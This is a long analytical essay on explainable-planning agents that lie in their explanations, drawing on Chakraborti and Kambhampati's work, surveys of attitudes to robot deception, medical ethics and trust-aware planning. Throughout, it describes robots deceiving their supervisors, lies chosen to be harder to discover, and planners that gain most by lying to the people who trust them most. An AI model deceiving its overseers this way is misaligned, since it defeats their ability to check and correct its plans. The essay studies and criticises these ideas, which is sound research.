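Ordinary model reconciliation therefore protects the person by requiring the agent's explanation to be true and its plan to be optimal in M^R. Without the truth requirement, the agent could lie in support of an optimal plan. It could also use true statements to support a suboptimal plan if the optimality requirement were dropped. The persuasion process drops both requirements, so the agent can lie in support of a suboptimal plan.

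The persuasion process can justify even an impossible plan because, unlike the method that trades explanation length against plan cost, it doesn't require the plan to be valid in M^R. If a robot took route B because of a fault, or because its owner wanted it to photograph something on the way, the process would still justify the route, and it might also justify a plan that serves nobody.

An agent that is allowed to invent facts can also defend a bad plan for longer. If the robot has to tell the truth, it can no longer justify route B once the person learns about y or z, and no other true fact can justify B while the person knows about route C. If the robot were allowed to lie, it could say that C had flooded.

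### Is the truth easier to compute?

Chakraborti and Kambhampati argue that telling the truth is always much easier computationally than thinking of possible lies. They quote the narrator of a novel, who observes that only one thing happens at a given time and place, while infinitely many things don't. Sreedharan and colleagues say more cautiously that telling the truth "might be an easier strategy".

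The argument is based on the number of models the search might have to consider. If the agent must tell the truth, it can change only the facts on which the two models differ, so there are 2^|M^R Δ M_h^R| candidate models, where Δ is the set of differences. For lies of commission, the paper gives a bound of 2^(|M^R| + |M_h^R|), because the agent can also change facts on which the models agree.

Even in a small problem, there can be many more candidate lies than true explanations. For the Fetch robot, Chakraborti and colleagues write out the conditions and effects of three actions: moving, tucking the arm and lowering the torso. The robot's model contains eight of these facts, and the person's contains five of the same eight. The three missing facts give 2^3 = 8 true candidates, while the bound for lies is 2^13 = 8,192. That bound counts the five shared facts twice, and the eight distinct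 facts have only 2^8 = 256 combinations. But the bound doesn't cover facts that neither model contains, such as rubble in the doorway.

The running example has 16 true candidates. If the robot may also lie about the door and the rubble in the doorway, it can change six facts, which gives 64 candidates. But the search starts with small updates, so it never has to check most of them.

In the worst case, the search for a lie takes fewer tests than the search for the truth, even though the space of possible lies is four times as large. Counting the empty update, the search for a lie needs at most 6 tests, because only four of the six one-fact updates fail. The search for the truth needs up to 10, because it has to try all four one-fact updates and then up to five of the six pairs, only two of which work.

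A larger space can never make the shortest successful update longer, because the true updates are still available, but it does contain more updates of each size. If the robot could change a hundred facts and the same two lies were still the only one-fact updates that worked, finding one could take 100 tests. In the running example, though, neither search needs more than three tests if it uses the shortcut of considering only facts about the plan and its current rival. Finding the truth takes three tests, first with no change, then with x, then with x and either y or z. Finding a lie takes two tests, or three if the search tries x first.

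The bounds also leave out lies of omission, which Chakraborti and Kambhampati call the easiest to compute. These lies have a target, so the agent needs to consider only subsets of what the person already believes. An agent could also aim at a false model prepared in advance, like a spy's cover story. This fits Kambhampati's description of a white lie as a move towards a model other than M^R. If the cover story differed from the person's model only in having no door, the agent would have only two candidates to consider, saying nothing and denying that the door exists. Finding the lie would then take almost no effort, although making up the cover story might take some.

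The best argument for the paper's claim is that a true explanation always exists, since the agent can fall back on listing every difference between the models. Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati (2022) note in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* that producing this list takes time proportional to the size of the models. A lying agent has no such guarantee, and in the Fetch example a search for a lie of omission would find nothing.

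Finding a short explanation is much harder. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that deciding whether a true explanation with exactly k facts exists is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ. Problems in this class ask whether there is some choice that holds up against every possible response. Here, the choice is an update, and each response is a cheaper plan that might still work. The proof writes the problem as a logical formula:

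∃X, Z ∀Y: φ₁(X) ∧ ¬φ₂(X, Y) ∧ φ₃(X, Z)

X represents the update, Y a possible shorter plan, and Z the plan the agent is explaining. In this version, every action has the same cost, so a shorter plan has a lower total cost. The condition φ₁ enforces the size of the update, φ₂ is true if the shorter plan reaches the goal in the updated model, and φ₃ is true if the agent's plan does.

The truth constraint affects this formula only by limiting the changes X can choose. Allowing untrue changes makes the formula longer but doesn't change its form. Finding a lie of a given size, in a fixed vocabulary, is therefore in the same class as finding a true explanation of that size. The other half of the proof, which shows that the problem is as hard as any in the class, covers only true explanations, so finding a lie could be easier.

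Each test also takes time. In *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems*, Sreedharan and Bercher (2026) say that the main difficulty is making sure no better plan exists in the updated model, and that most methods still search blindly through updates in order of size. A false update has to pass the same test as a true one. Some lies may make the test easier. For example, "There is no door" leaves the person with only one route to consider.

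The paper's claim therefore holds for the number of possible lies, and for an agent that simply lists every difference. It doesn't hold in general for the work of finding a short explanation. A designer can't rely on computational difficulty to keep an agent honest.

### Whether someone has to program the lies

Chakraborti and Kambhampati argue that an agent may withhold information by accident when it gives a short explanation, but it lies only if someone explicitly programs it to. This is true of the algorithm as published, because the truth constraint is part of the search.

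But very little programming may be needed. In the 2017 algorithm, M^R only determines which facts the search may add or remove. To get lies of omission, a programmer could run the same procedure with an empty model in place of M^R. Chakraborti and Kambhampati acknowledge at the end of their 2018 paper that all its manipulative behaviors come from existing algorithms with "slight modifications".

The same is true of a newer design by Sreedharan and Bercher, which turns the search for an explanation into a contest between two simulated players. The first chooses an update and carries out the agent's plan, and the second tries to show that the plan fails or that a shorter one exists. The first player can choose only changes that bring the person's model closer to M^R. If a programmer also let it remove the door, it could choose that lie, and the second player would test it as it would a true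 update.

A system that learns from people's reactions may not need anyone to program its lies. In their 2020 survey, Chakraborti and colleagues describe a method that learns to predict whether a person will find a step in a plan reasonable after hearing certain facts, instead of estimating M_h^R directly. It then searches for facts that make the step seem reasonable. They warn that explanations produced this way may satisfy the people who hear them without being true. As they describe the method, it still selects facts about the agent's own model, so it could not state a falsehood unless someone removed that restriction too. Without the restriction, the system could learn to lie because people found some false explanations more satisfying than true ones, and nobody would have to specify an empty model or invent a Wumpus.

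## The survey on lying in a rescue team

A designer who was thinking of dropping the truth constraint might want to know whether people would mind. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, put the question to 147 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Chakraborti and Kambhampati had already reported the same answers a year earlier, in their preprint *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*

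The participants, who earned $1 each, imagined that they belonged to a two-member team searching one floor of a building for victims after an earthquake. They saw a blueprint with both members' starting positions, considered three situations and rated seven statements on a five-point scale of agreement. There were three groups:

- 49 people had a human teammate and considered misleading that person.
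- 50 people judged a robot that misled its human teammate.
- 48 people had a robot teammate and considered misleading it.

Nobody in any group imagined being misled.

### Three ways to mislead a teammate

In the first situation, the participant doesn't know where their teammate will search next. By falsely reporting that a certain area is already clear, the participant can send the teammate to the right and concentrate on the upper half of the floor themselves. The team has little bandwidth for messages, and the false report saves a discussion about who goes where. Chakraborti and Kambhampati call this belief shaping.

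In the second situation, the teammate asks about the roundabout route because the blueprint shows a direct path through a door. The participant can list the heaps of rubble that now block that path, or falsely say that the door itself is blocked.

The third situation involves no message. The participant wants to get into the left block of the building but has no key to the door. Blocking the teammate's path to the right would force the teammate to go through that door, which would let the participant get in. The teammate ends up with a less efficient route and doesn't know anyone arranged it. Chakraborti and Kambhampati call this stigmergy, a term for influencing others by changing their surroundings instead of communicating with them.

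For each situation, participants first rated a statement that the behavior was fine because it helped. They then rated it again, assuming that someone would replay the team's actions at the end and the teammate would probably find out. The seventh statement was about another explanation for the roundabout route, that the left and right blocks don't connect in the upper part of the map. This is accurate, but the person or robot giving the explanation hadn't used it to work out the plan.

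### How people answered

| Behavior | Person misleads person | Robot misleads person | Person misleads robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| False "all clear" | split | split | split |
| The same, if the teammate finds out | split | split | split |
| False "the door is blocked" | mostly in favor | mostly in favor | about 60% in favor |
| The same, if the teammate finds out | no longer in favor | no longer in favor | still in favor |
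| Accurate explanation not used in planning | over half in favor, 15% opposed | about 10 points more support | about 20 points more support |
| Blocking the teammate's path | ambivalent | more support | about 60% in favor |
| The same, if the teammate finds out | less support | less support | less support, but still the most |

Most people held one of two opposing views on the false "all clear", and few were in between. Their views depended little on who was misleading whom or whether the teammate would find out.

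People were more willing to accept the lie about the door. Chakraborti and Kambhampati report no reasons from the participants, but a likely one is that this lie is nearly true. The direct path really is impassable, so the teammate is wrong only about where the obstruction is. The false "all clear" could do much more harm, because any victims in that area would remain there unless someone went back to search it. The written scenario doesn't mention anyone doing so.

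When the teammate was human, support for the lie about the door disappeared once participants knew that the teammate would find out. A robot's designer should probably pay more attention to this answer than to the one participants gave before they knew, because a robot that explains itself every day has many chances to be caught lying, even if nobody replays its actions.

The accurate explanation did best, although Sreedharan and colleagues have suggested that an explanation reconstructed afterwards might itself count as a lie. Most participants don't seem to have been troubled by that. This explanation also weakens the case for the lie it was meant to accompany. "The two blocks don't connect up there" is short and true, whereas the scenario presents a choice between a long list of true facts and one short falsehood. In the running example, the robot could likewise say, "Every route through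 the door has rubble on it," which would make route C look best without a lie or a list. Participants saw the accurate explanation only after they had rated the lie, so their support for lying may partly reflect the lack of a better option.

To find such a sentence on its own, the robot would need a vocabulary that covers whole groups of routes as well as individual heaps of rubble. Solving that technical problem seems a better use of a designer's time than teaching the robot to lie.

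### Lying to people and lying to robots

Chakraborti and Kambhampati suggest that machines might remove the moral discomfort of lying, since a robot doesn't feel bad about misleading a teammate or being misled. The participants seem to have accepted this only when the robot was the one being misled. Across all seven answers combined, support for misleading a human teammate was similar whether a person or a robot did it, but support was about 10 points higher when the teammate was a robot.

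The path-blocking scenario is a partial exception, because people were more tolerant when a robot did this to a human. Chakraborti and Kambhampati think the participants may have been making allowances for a robot's limited abilities, as people do with robots that ask passersby for help with an elevator. A robot that can't unlock a door has a better excuse for waiting for someone else to open it.

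For an agent that explains its plans to people, the relevant respondents are those who judged a robot misleading a human. The survey's most striking figure, the 60% support for the lie about the door, comes from people who imagined lying to a robot. It mostly shows how little they worried about the robot, and is weak evidence of whether they would want a robot to lie to them.

### Problems with the questions and the sample

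Each statement contained its own justification. Participants rated "It is fine to provide this untrue information since it achieves greater teaming performance." Someone who thinks lies usually damage a team had no obvious way to answer. They could accept the premise and agree, or reject it and disagree, but their disagreement would count as a moral objection. Real rescuers would also have to judge for themselves whether the lie would help, with incomplete information and perhaps an interest in getting their own way.

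The wording is even odder in the path-blocking scenario, where both statements again refer to "this untrue information" although the participant tells the teammate nothing. The preprint and the published paper both have this wording. Participants might have taken the phrase to mean the misleading appearance of the blocked path, or ignored it and judged the blocking itself. Either way, their answers are weak evidence about lying.

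The groups were also small. A result of 60 percent in a group of 48, or about 29 people, has a margin of error of roughly 14 points in either direction, so true support among people like these could be anywhere from a little under half to nearly three quarters. When two groups are compared on a single question, the margin is about 20 points, so a 10-point difference could easily be chance. The combined results rest on more answers, but the same 147 people gave all of them, so they add less certainty than the same number of answers from different people would.

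The authors seem to have become more cautious. They called the 60% support for blocking a robot's path "significantly positive" in the preprint but "relatively more positive" in the published version.

### A positive public?

Chakraborti and Kambhampati conclude that the public seems to view lying for the greater good positively, especially if the teammate won't find out, and they describe the participants as open to deception. This is hard to reconcile with their report that each of the three groups split into two camps when they combined the answers to all the questions, and with their statement that misleading a teammate is a difficult question whether or not a robot is involved.

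Part of the problem is that the paper groups neutral answers with positive ones when it reports that most participants were positive or neutral toward most of the behaviors. Suppose 45% of people agreed with a statement, 15% were neutral and 40% disagreed. Then 60% would be positive or neutral, but 55% would be negative or neutral. When opinion is divided like this, both descriptions can be true, and neither is very informative.

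The split matters in practice because a robot works with individuals. If nearly half of all users would object to a lie, a robot that tells it to everyone will wrong many of them, even if the survey's average response is slightly positive.

The university's publicity left out most of the qualifications. ASU News' *When is it OK for AI to lie?* (January 2019) reported that public perception "is positive toward AI lying for the greater good," and mentioned neither the two camps nor the effect of getting caught. It also quoted Kambhampati as saying, "We got a sense of when people are willing to be told white lies." But none of the groups considered being lied to. Two considered telling lies, and the third judged a robot that lied to someone else.

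Sreedharan and colleagues later cited the paper in their book as work on when and why agents should consider lying. It is useful as a first look at how people react to the idea. But a survey of opinions can't establish whether an agent should lie, and the responses to this one were closely split.

### Later surveys of attitudes to lying machines

Sarkadi, Mei and Awad (2023) later filled some of the gaps in *Should My Agent Lie for Me?*, which surveyed 424 people in the United States about deception at work. Each participant read five stories, about a secretary, a marketing expert, a lawyer, and spokespeople for a drug company and a government. The deceiver was a human in some versions and a machine in others. The deception could benefit the participant, target the participant, or involve only other people.

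Participants rated the machine's deception 0.02 points more permissible than the human's on a scale from 0 to 10, a negligible difference. They trusted the two about equally and were equally willing to use their services. In the rescue survey, it also mattered little whether the liar was human.

Imagining oneself as the target also made little difference. Participants who did so gave ratings about 0.3 points lower than those who read about strangers, a difference that could be due to chance. This is some reassurance about the rescue survey, which never asked participants to imagine themselves as the target. But people who find out that a marketing machine has misled them may react differently from people who only imagine it.

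The average rating was fairly high, at about 7 out of 10. Sarkadi and colleagues don't state this figure in their main results, but it can be calculated from the regression they publish. They suggest that people rated the deceivers highly because they saw them as doing their jobs. The stories may also have been rather mild. The marketing machine, for example, designs offers that look better than they are by exploiting the fact that many people think a quarter is more than a third, but it never says anything false. In this report's terms, that is closer to a misleading partial explanation than to a lie.

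Participants assigned about half a point less responsibility to whoever benefited from the deception when the deceiver was a machine. This is worrying if it holds up, because a company might escape some of the blame for a lie by having a machine tell it.

More religious participants found the deception more permissible and trusted the deceivers more, but also assigned more responsibility to everyone involved. Sarkadi and colleagues treat this as a sign that religious belief affects how people see deceptive machines. It could also mean that some people choose higher numbers on every scale. The quality of the answers is also a concern, since only 424 of the 810 people recruited passed the attention checks and finished the survey. Chakraborti and Kambhampati recruited from the same website and don't mention any such checks.

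The kind of deception seems to matter more than who does the deceiving. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024), 498 people each read one of three stories and rated the robot's behavior from −100 (disapprove) to +100 (approve). They also rated how deceptive it was, from 0 to 100:

| What the robot does | Average approval | Average deceptiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Tells an elderly woman that her dead husband is alive | +23 | 62 |
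| Secretly records people while working as a housekeeper | −75 | 78 |
| Acts as if it feels pain while moving a heavy object | −39 | 60 |

The outright lie was the only behavior people approved of on average, even though they saw it as deceptive, about as deceptive as the pretended pain. When the researchers asked how they would justify it, 64 people mentioned preventing harm and 34 mentioned sparing the woman's feelings. Only 10 said nothing could justify it, compared with 58 for the secret recording. But opinions varied widely, as in the rescue survey. The standard deviation was 59 points around an average of 23, so many participants must have disapproved.

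In both the secret recording and the case of the robot that wanted to relax by the pool, the robot appears to do one job while pursuing another aim. People disliked this far more than a false statement made for the listener's sake, and most also called someone else deceptive, usually the owner of the house. A designer who worries only about false statements may therefore overlook the behavior that people resent most.

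Risk also appears to matter. Rogers, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *What Should a Robot Do?*, asked 82 people whether a robot should deceive someone who was learning a task. When the robot was teaching an older adult to sort pills, 74% wanted it to be truthful because the stakes were high, and 70% said the same when it was teaching a child to swim. For a board game with an older adult, only a minority objected to deception on principle. About 39% thought it was always fine for the robot to bend the rules or lose on purpose, and another 32% thought it depended on the situation. People were stricter when a child had just made a poor move, and 52% said the robot shouldn't lose deliberately even if the child was frustrated.

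In *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, Cruz, Chen and colleagues describe three related surveys they ran in early 2023, one of which appears to have supplied these 82 responses. They too report that risk and the person's age affect whether people accept deception, but they warn that the scenarios differ in more than risk. For instance, both low-risk scenarios involve a game, and the word "game" alone might make people more lenient.

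Even if people oppose lies when the stakes are high, participants in the rescue survey may have been fairly tolerant of them because Chakraborti and Kambhampati told them that the lie would help the team. In the pill-sorting case, the lie itself adds to the danger, since false praise could leave someone sorting their pills wrongly. If participants in the rescue survey had been left to work out what might happen to a victim in an area falsely reported as clear, their answers might have been more like those about the pills.

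Attitudes to deception can also change quickly. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a study of people's views on the tactics an automated representative might use to negotiate for them. People became more willing to endorse deception after dealing with a tough, competitive agent and less willing after dealing with a fair one, although neither agent had deceived them.

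## When a lie for the team's benefit could be justified

Chakraborti and Kambhampati look to medicine to judge whether an agent should ever lie. They describe the relationship between doctor and patient as perhaps the only one in which people have considered lies acceptable, useful or even necessary. Like a doctor, the robot in the damaged building has information that the other person lacks and can use it to steer that person's decisions.

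### What doctors have concealed

The oldest advice Chakraborti and Kambhampati quote comes from *Decorum*, an ancient Greek work on how physicians should behave, traditionally attributed to Hippocrates. It advises physicians to conceal most things from patients during treatment and to reveal nothing about their present or future condition, because many patients have got worse after hearing such news. In the nineteenth century, the American physician Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that patients have no more right to all the truth a doctor knows than to all the medicine in the doctor's saddlebag. Both writers let the doctor decide how much of the truth to tell, as with any other treatment. Chakraborti and Kambhampati admit that their own position on deception by robots is "similarly patronizing".

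Chakraborti and Kambhampati name two main sources of deception in medicine. One is the wish to hide mistakes. Patients may not admit that they skipped their treatment, and doctors may fear a lawsuit. The other is bad news, which doctors may hold back for fear that it will demoralize the patient and slow their recovery. They set aside the first source because they are interested in deception for the greater good. A designer can't set it aside so easily, because the persuasion process can be used to defend a plan that resulted from a fault just as well as a good plan, and the person who hears the explanation can't tell which kind of plan it defends.

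Hiding bad news is closer to what they have in mind, but the parallel is still weak. A doctor may hide a grim prognosis to spare the patient. *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (Brewer Gillham, 2024) describes such lies as breaking one social norm to uphold another. The robot's lie about the door only shortens the explanation by one statement, without sparing anyone's feelings.

Placebos may be a better comparison. A doctor prescribes a placebo knowing that it has no clinical effect, because patients often feel better after taking it. Chakraborti and Kambhampati list three conditions for the rare cases in which this might be acceptable, though they credit the list to a volume of David Hume's essays, almost certainly by mistake. The illness must often respond to placebos, the alternatives must be ineffective or risky, and the patient must have a strong need for some prescription. By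 the same standard, a robot could lie only if no true explanation would work safely. The lie about the door fails this test, because "There is rubble here and here" is true, harmless and sufficient.

Placebos also depend on patients trusting their doctors. If people learn that doctors routinely deceive them, that trust erodes and the placebos may stop working. The philosopher Sissela Bok calls this cumulative harm. A doctor who considers one lie at a time will probably underestimate this harm, because much of it falls on other doctors and their patients.

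In their 2019 paper on how agents can lie, Chakraborti and Kambhampati use doctors deceiving patients as their main example of lying for someone's own good. They say that doctors now do this less, especially because of concerns about trust. Support for the practice has also fallen considerably among both doctors and patients.

### What the patient agreed to

If a doctor hides part of the truth, it is unclear what the patient has consented to. Chakraborti and Kambhampati illustrate the problem with two English court cases, although they get some of the details wrong.

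The first case, from 1767, concerned a broken leg. In their account, a surgeon broke it again without the patient's consent after an earlier operation had gone badly, then botched the new operation too. They call the case "Slater vs Blaker vs Stapleton", but *Medical Jurisprudence, Volume 3* lists it as Slater v. Baker and Stapleton. Baker and Stapleton were both surgeons and were defendants together. Baker gave his own account in *Facts as they were* of the case, which the surgeons lost "for disuniting a Callus", meaning they had separated the new bone joining the fracture.

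The second case shows more about why consent matters, because the judges disagreed about it. A neurosurgeon, Mr Afshar, advised Miss Chester to have an operation for her long-standing back pain. He failed to warn her that it carried a 1–2% risk of serious nerve damage, however skilfully he performed it. He operated without negligence three days after first seeing her, and she suffered that damage. The trial judge found that she would have postponed the operation if warned, but didn't find that she would never have had it. A later operation would have carried the same risk, so the surgeon's silence deprived her of a choice without making the operation more dangerous.

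The surgeon in *Chester v. Afshar* (2004) lost by three votes to two in the House of Lords. The judge in the later case *Crossman v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust* explained that the majority had modified the usual causation rules to vindicate the patient's right of choice. Lord Steyn, who was in the majority, quoted the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's view that autonomy lets people shape their lives by their own values, even if they choose badly. Lord Bingham, who dissented, agreed that the right to a warning was important, but didn't think the law should award potentially very large damages when the doctor's failure hadn't made the patient physically worse off.

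Chakraborti and Kambhampati summarize the case mostly correctly, but they say that the court found the surgeon "guilty", when this was a civil claim for negligence. They also say that the *defendant* didn't have to prove she would have refused the surgery, when the patient was the claimant.

The judges' disagreement also applies to the robot. Suppose the robot says there is no door, and the person approves route C, as they would have if told the truth. Lord Bingham's reasoning implies that the lie caused no loss that calls for compensation, while the majority's implies that the person lost the chance to make an informed decision, even though they would have decided the same way. Justifying the lie only by how well the plan turns out ignores that loss.

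Miss Chester sued over a missing warning and Slater over an operation he hadn't agreed to, so neither case is about a lie told for the patient's good. They are weak support for Chakraborti and Kambhampati's claim that courts have almost always ruled against the doctor when deception has led to failed treatment. Two cases couldn't establish that anyway, and in one of them two of the five judges sided with the surgeon.

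English law did partly allow for the attitude in *Decorum*. Lord Steyn accepted that in "wholly exceptional cases" a surgeon might not have to warn a patient, if withholding the warning was objectively in the patient's best interests. But this exception does not excuse a false statement.

### Agreeing to be deceived

Chakraborti and Kambhampati conclude that designers should either avoid deception or get people to agree in advance that the agent may deceive them for the greater good. They expect such an agreement to affect later interactions. Someone who has agreed that the robot may lie can't take its statements at face value. When it reports rubble, they won't know whether the rubble exists or the robot made it up to justify its plan.

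A narrower agreement would avoid this. For instance, the person might agree that "the door is blocked" can mean that no route through the door is worth taking. But then the robot wouldn't be lying when it said so, because both would know what the words meant. The same is true of any agreement precise enough to protect the person, and a vague one would give them a reason to doubt everything the robot says. Neither kind covers anyone outside the team, such as an earthquake victim in an area that the robot falsely reports as clear.

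### Where the comparison fails

Chakraborti and Kambhampati themselves warn against relying too heavily on the medical comparison. They cite research that describes treatment as a kind of show directed by the doctor, in which patients knowingly play their part because they expect to regain their autonomy, free of both symptoms and dependence on the doctor. Someone could therefore defend a lie that speeds recovery on the grounds that the patient loses control temporarily but has more of it later.

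People generally have no such understanding with a machine. The person outside the damaged building isn't ill, and the robot's lie, if anything, makes them more dependent on it, because their map now has another error that only the robot knows about.

The two relationships also differ in who is in charge. Patients defer to the doctor, but the person who wants a photograph of the swimming pool supervises the robot. A robot that lies to its supervisor is more like a junior doctor who lies to the surgeon in charge, which the advice in *Decorum* does not support.

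Chakraborti and Kambhampati also cite a claim that patients' autonomy has historically taken precedence over doing good and avoiding harm. That claim is hard to reconcile with *Decorum*, or with Lord Steyn's remark that medical paternalism "no longer rules", which implies that it once did. Respect for patients' autonomy seems to be a fairly recent priority, and it is a reason not to lie to them.

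### Arguments for an agent that lies

The philosopher Alistair Isaac and the computer scientist Will Bridewell make a broader case for deceptive machines in *White Lies on Silver Tongues* (2017). They argue that many technically deceptive remarks help people get along, and that robots will need to make such remarks to fit into human society. In their view, the ethics of a statement depend on the speaker's underlying goal, not just on whether the statement is true. Chakraborti and Kambhampati cite the essay to support the idea that agents may need to deceive when this helps the team.

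The argument is plausible for small talk, and a robot could learn to be polite without ever lying about the building. If it says that a request was no trouble, nobody is likely to base a plan on that. But a person who asks why the robot chose a route will add the answer to their map and may send a crew somewhere because of it.

Sreedharan and colleagues give a more practical reason. An exact explanation may take too much effort to communicate or take the other person too long to work through, so a simpler falsehood could help the team. This argument is strongest in an emergency, when a few minutes might save a life. Even then, a lie is necessary only if no short true statement would do and the person refuses to wait for a longer one.

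Chakraborti and Kambhampati also mention that people may be more likely to accept a lie than the truth. This is a weak argument for lying, because someone who hears the robot's real reasons and still rejects the plan may have noticed a problem that the robot missed.

### Arguments against it

Kantian philosophers object to lying whatever it achieves. They often argue that a person can't consent to a lie while it is deceiving them, so the liar is using them instead of reasoning with them. Utilitarians judge a lie by its consequences, as Chakraborti and Kambhampati do when they argue for the greater good. Many people would find an absolute ban too strict if a lie were the only way to save someone's life. But the Kantian objection is much stronger when a robot lies to its supervisor just to make an explanation one sentence shorter, because the supervisor asked for the explanation in order to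 judge the plan.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?*, take a position between these two. They argue that the ethics of a lie depend on whether the speaker invites trust. In some negotiations, both sides expect bluffing, so a false claim about the lowest acceptable price may not betray anyone. By this standard, a robot's lie about its plan is hard to defend. The person asks for an explanation because the robot knows things they don't, and giving one invites them to rely on it.

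*Truthful AI* counts a falsehood as a lie only if it was selected for the speaker's benefit, so one told for the team might not qualify. But the paper also defines negligent falsehoods, which are statements unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. The robot's falsehood seems to fit that definition, since the robot knows that the door exists and the definition makes no exception for good intentions.

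Another problem Sreedharan and colleagues raise is that the robot may be wrong. It may have a faulty sensor, the building may have changed, or it may have overlooked something in its calculations. A lie that seemed helpful could then cause harm the robot hadn't foreseen. They also suggest that people may be much more critical of a robot that chose to lie than of one that made an honest mistake.

Giving the real reasons for a plan makes such mistakes easier to catch. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues describe RADAR, a system that helps a fire commander plan a response. In one example, RADAR explains that the commander has to alert the fire chief before sending out big engines or rescuers. The commander accepts this for the rescuers but rejects it for the engines, and RADAR replans with the correction. Similarly, someone who hears about heap x can tell the robot that a crew cleared it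 an hour ago. If the robot has told them instead that there is no door, they have no reason to mention the heap, and the robot's mistake goes uncorrected.

### When the two will work together again

Chakraborti and Kambhampati argue that lies are hard to justify over repeated dealings unless the designer can put a value on trust. A simple calculation shows why. Let g be what a lie saves, p the chance that the person discovers it, and V the value of the trust they would then lose. The expected gain is g − pV, so the lie pays only if

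g > p × V

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a lie saves one minute of explanation and has a 5% chance of discovery. If the person discovers it, they will spend an extra minute checking the robot's explanation on every later task. The value of the lost trust, in minutes, is then simply the number of tasks still to come:

| Tasks still to come | Trust lost if discovered (V) | Expected loss (p × V) | Does the lie pay? |
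|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 minutes | 0 minutes | yes |
| 10 | 10 minutes | 0.5 minutes | yes |
| 20 | 20 minutes | 1 minute | breaks even |
| 100 | 100 minutes | 5 minutes | no |

A lie is easiest to defend when the agent and the person will never work together again and the benefit is large. A robot leading a stranger out of a burning building might say that the fire is further away than it is, to prevent panic. This lie resembles a doctor softening bad news much more than the lie about the door does, although the robot might prevent panic just as well by saying "Follow me."

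The calculation can also include Bok's cumulative harm. With ten tasks left, the lie in the illustration saves one minute, against an expected loss of half a minute from reduced trust. But if two colleagues, who also have ten tasks left with robots of the same kind, would hear about the lie and start checking too, the expected loss rises to 1.5 minutes, which is more than the lie saves. A robot that considers only its own relationship with one person would still tell the lie.

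The risk that the robot is wrong can outweigh the lie's benefit even on the last task. If there were a 2% chance that the lie would waste an hour of a crew's time, the expected loss would be 1.2 minutes, more than the lie saves. This calculation should include only harm beyond what the truth would cause, since a true but partial explanation can also send a crew to the wrong place.

The inequality has a serious flaw as a rule for an agent's behavior, though, because the agent can satisfy it by choosing lies that are harder to discover. With a hundred tasks left, the expected loss from the lie in the table is greater than the benefit, but if the chance of discovery fell from 5% to 0.5%, the expected loss would be only half a minute and the benefit would again be greater. The calculation counts no loss from an undiscovered lie, although the majority in *Chester v. Afshar* would say that the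 person had still lost something.

### Putting trust into a planner's costs

Values like p and V would have to come from somewhere. Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Aware Planning*, show how a planner can take trust into account, although they don't model lying. Their robot carries out a series of tasks for a supervisor whose trust has several levels. At each level, the supervisor watches the robot with some probability ω, which falls as trust rises. The robot can follow a plan that the supervisor expects or has accepted after an explanation, or it can follow its own cheapest plan without explaining it. If the supervisor sees a surprising plan, they may stop the robot, which wastes the work done so far and leaves the goal unmet. The expected cost of a plan is therefore

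(1 − ω) × (cost if the supervisor isn't watching) + ω × (cost if they are)

Using data from people who supervised a simulated robot, Zahedi and colleagues estimated that a supervisor would watch the robot about 72% of the time at the lowest of four trust levels and 23% at the highest. Suppose the robot's lowest-cost plan has a cost of 10 if nobody watches and 50 if the supervisor watches and stops it, while the plan the supervisor expects has a cost of 20 either way. At the lowest trust level, the first plan has an expected cost of about 39, so the robot should follow the plan the supervisor expects. At the highest, the first plan's expected cost is about 19, slightly less than the 20 for the plan the supervisor expects.

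The robot also considers how each choice will affect trust on later tasks. An expected plan raises trust by one level, unless it is already at the top. A surprising plan does the same if the supervisor doesn't watch and later finds that the robot has reached the goal. If the supervisor watches, trust may stay the same or fall by one level. Under most of the settings Zahedi and colleagues tried, the best policy was to build trust with expected plans at the two lower levels and follow the plans that took the least effort at the two higher ones.

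In this model, explanations contain only true information, and trust never falls by more than one level at a time. A designer who wanted to include lies would have to estimate how far trust falls when someone discovers one, perhaps long after the task is over. The designer would also have to account for people checking least when they trust most. If the chance of discovering a lie were proportional to the chance that someone is watching, it would be about a third as high at the top trust level as at the bottom. The planner would then have the most to gain from lying to the people who trusted it most, unless the penalty for a discovered lie were at least three times as large at the top level.

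## Experiments on people given misleading explanations

To test whether a robot's lie would work on people, researchers have to give some people a misleading explanation, give others a different one or none, and compare what the groups accept. A survey can only record what people think of a lying robot.

There is little evidence on explanations of plans, and much of it concerns true ones. Chakraborti and colleagues found that most participants who played the commander outside the damaged building identified the correct choice, and that a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, showed 100 people explanations of why a robot took one action instead of another, and also reported better understanding and more trust. More trust is desirable only if the robot is trustworthy.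 Cates and Sreedharan (2026), in *Mental Model-based Generation of Lies for Insider Threat Modeling*, report a small study in which most people who heard a false reason for a robot's odd route let it continue, while most who heard no reason stopped it. Larger experiments on other kinds of AI advice better show how much an explanation adds and when people recognize that it is misleading.

### False explanations of news headlines

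Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing*, had 1,192 people in the United States judge whether statements were true. About half saw news headlines and the rest saw trivia. Each person rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system gave its own verdict, and the participant could change their rating. About half the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason for it.

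GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the explanations in advance. One false headline said that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The AI system called this true on the grounds that the organization was launching a nationwide bus tour for a campaign called "Abortion Without Apology". The researchers discarded irrelevant and incoherent explanations, so the experiment tested deceptive explanations that were close to their best.

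For headlines, a wrong verdict had a large effect by itself, and a deceptive reason increased it. The table gives the changes in belief, in points on the five-point scale:

| Headline | Effect of a wrong verdict | Further effect of a deceptive reason |
|---|---|---|
| False | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| True | −1.72 | −0.72 |

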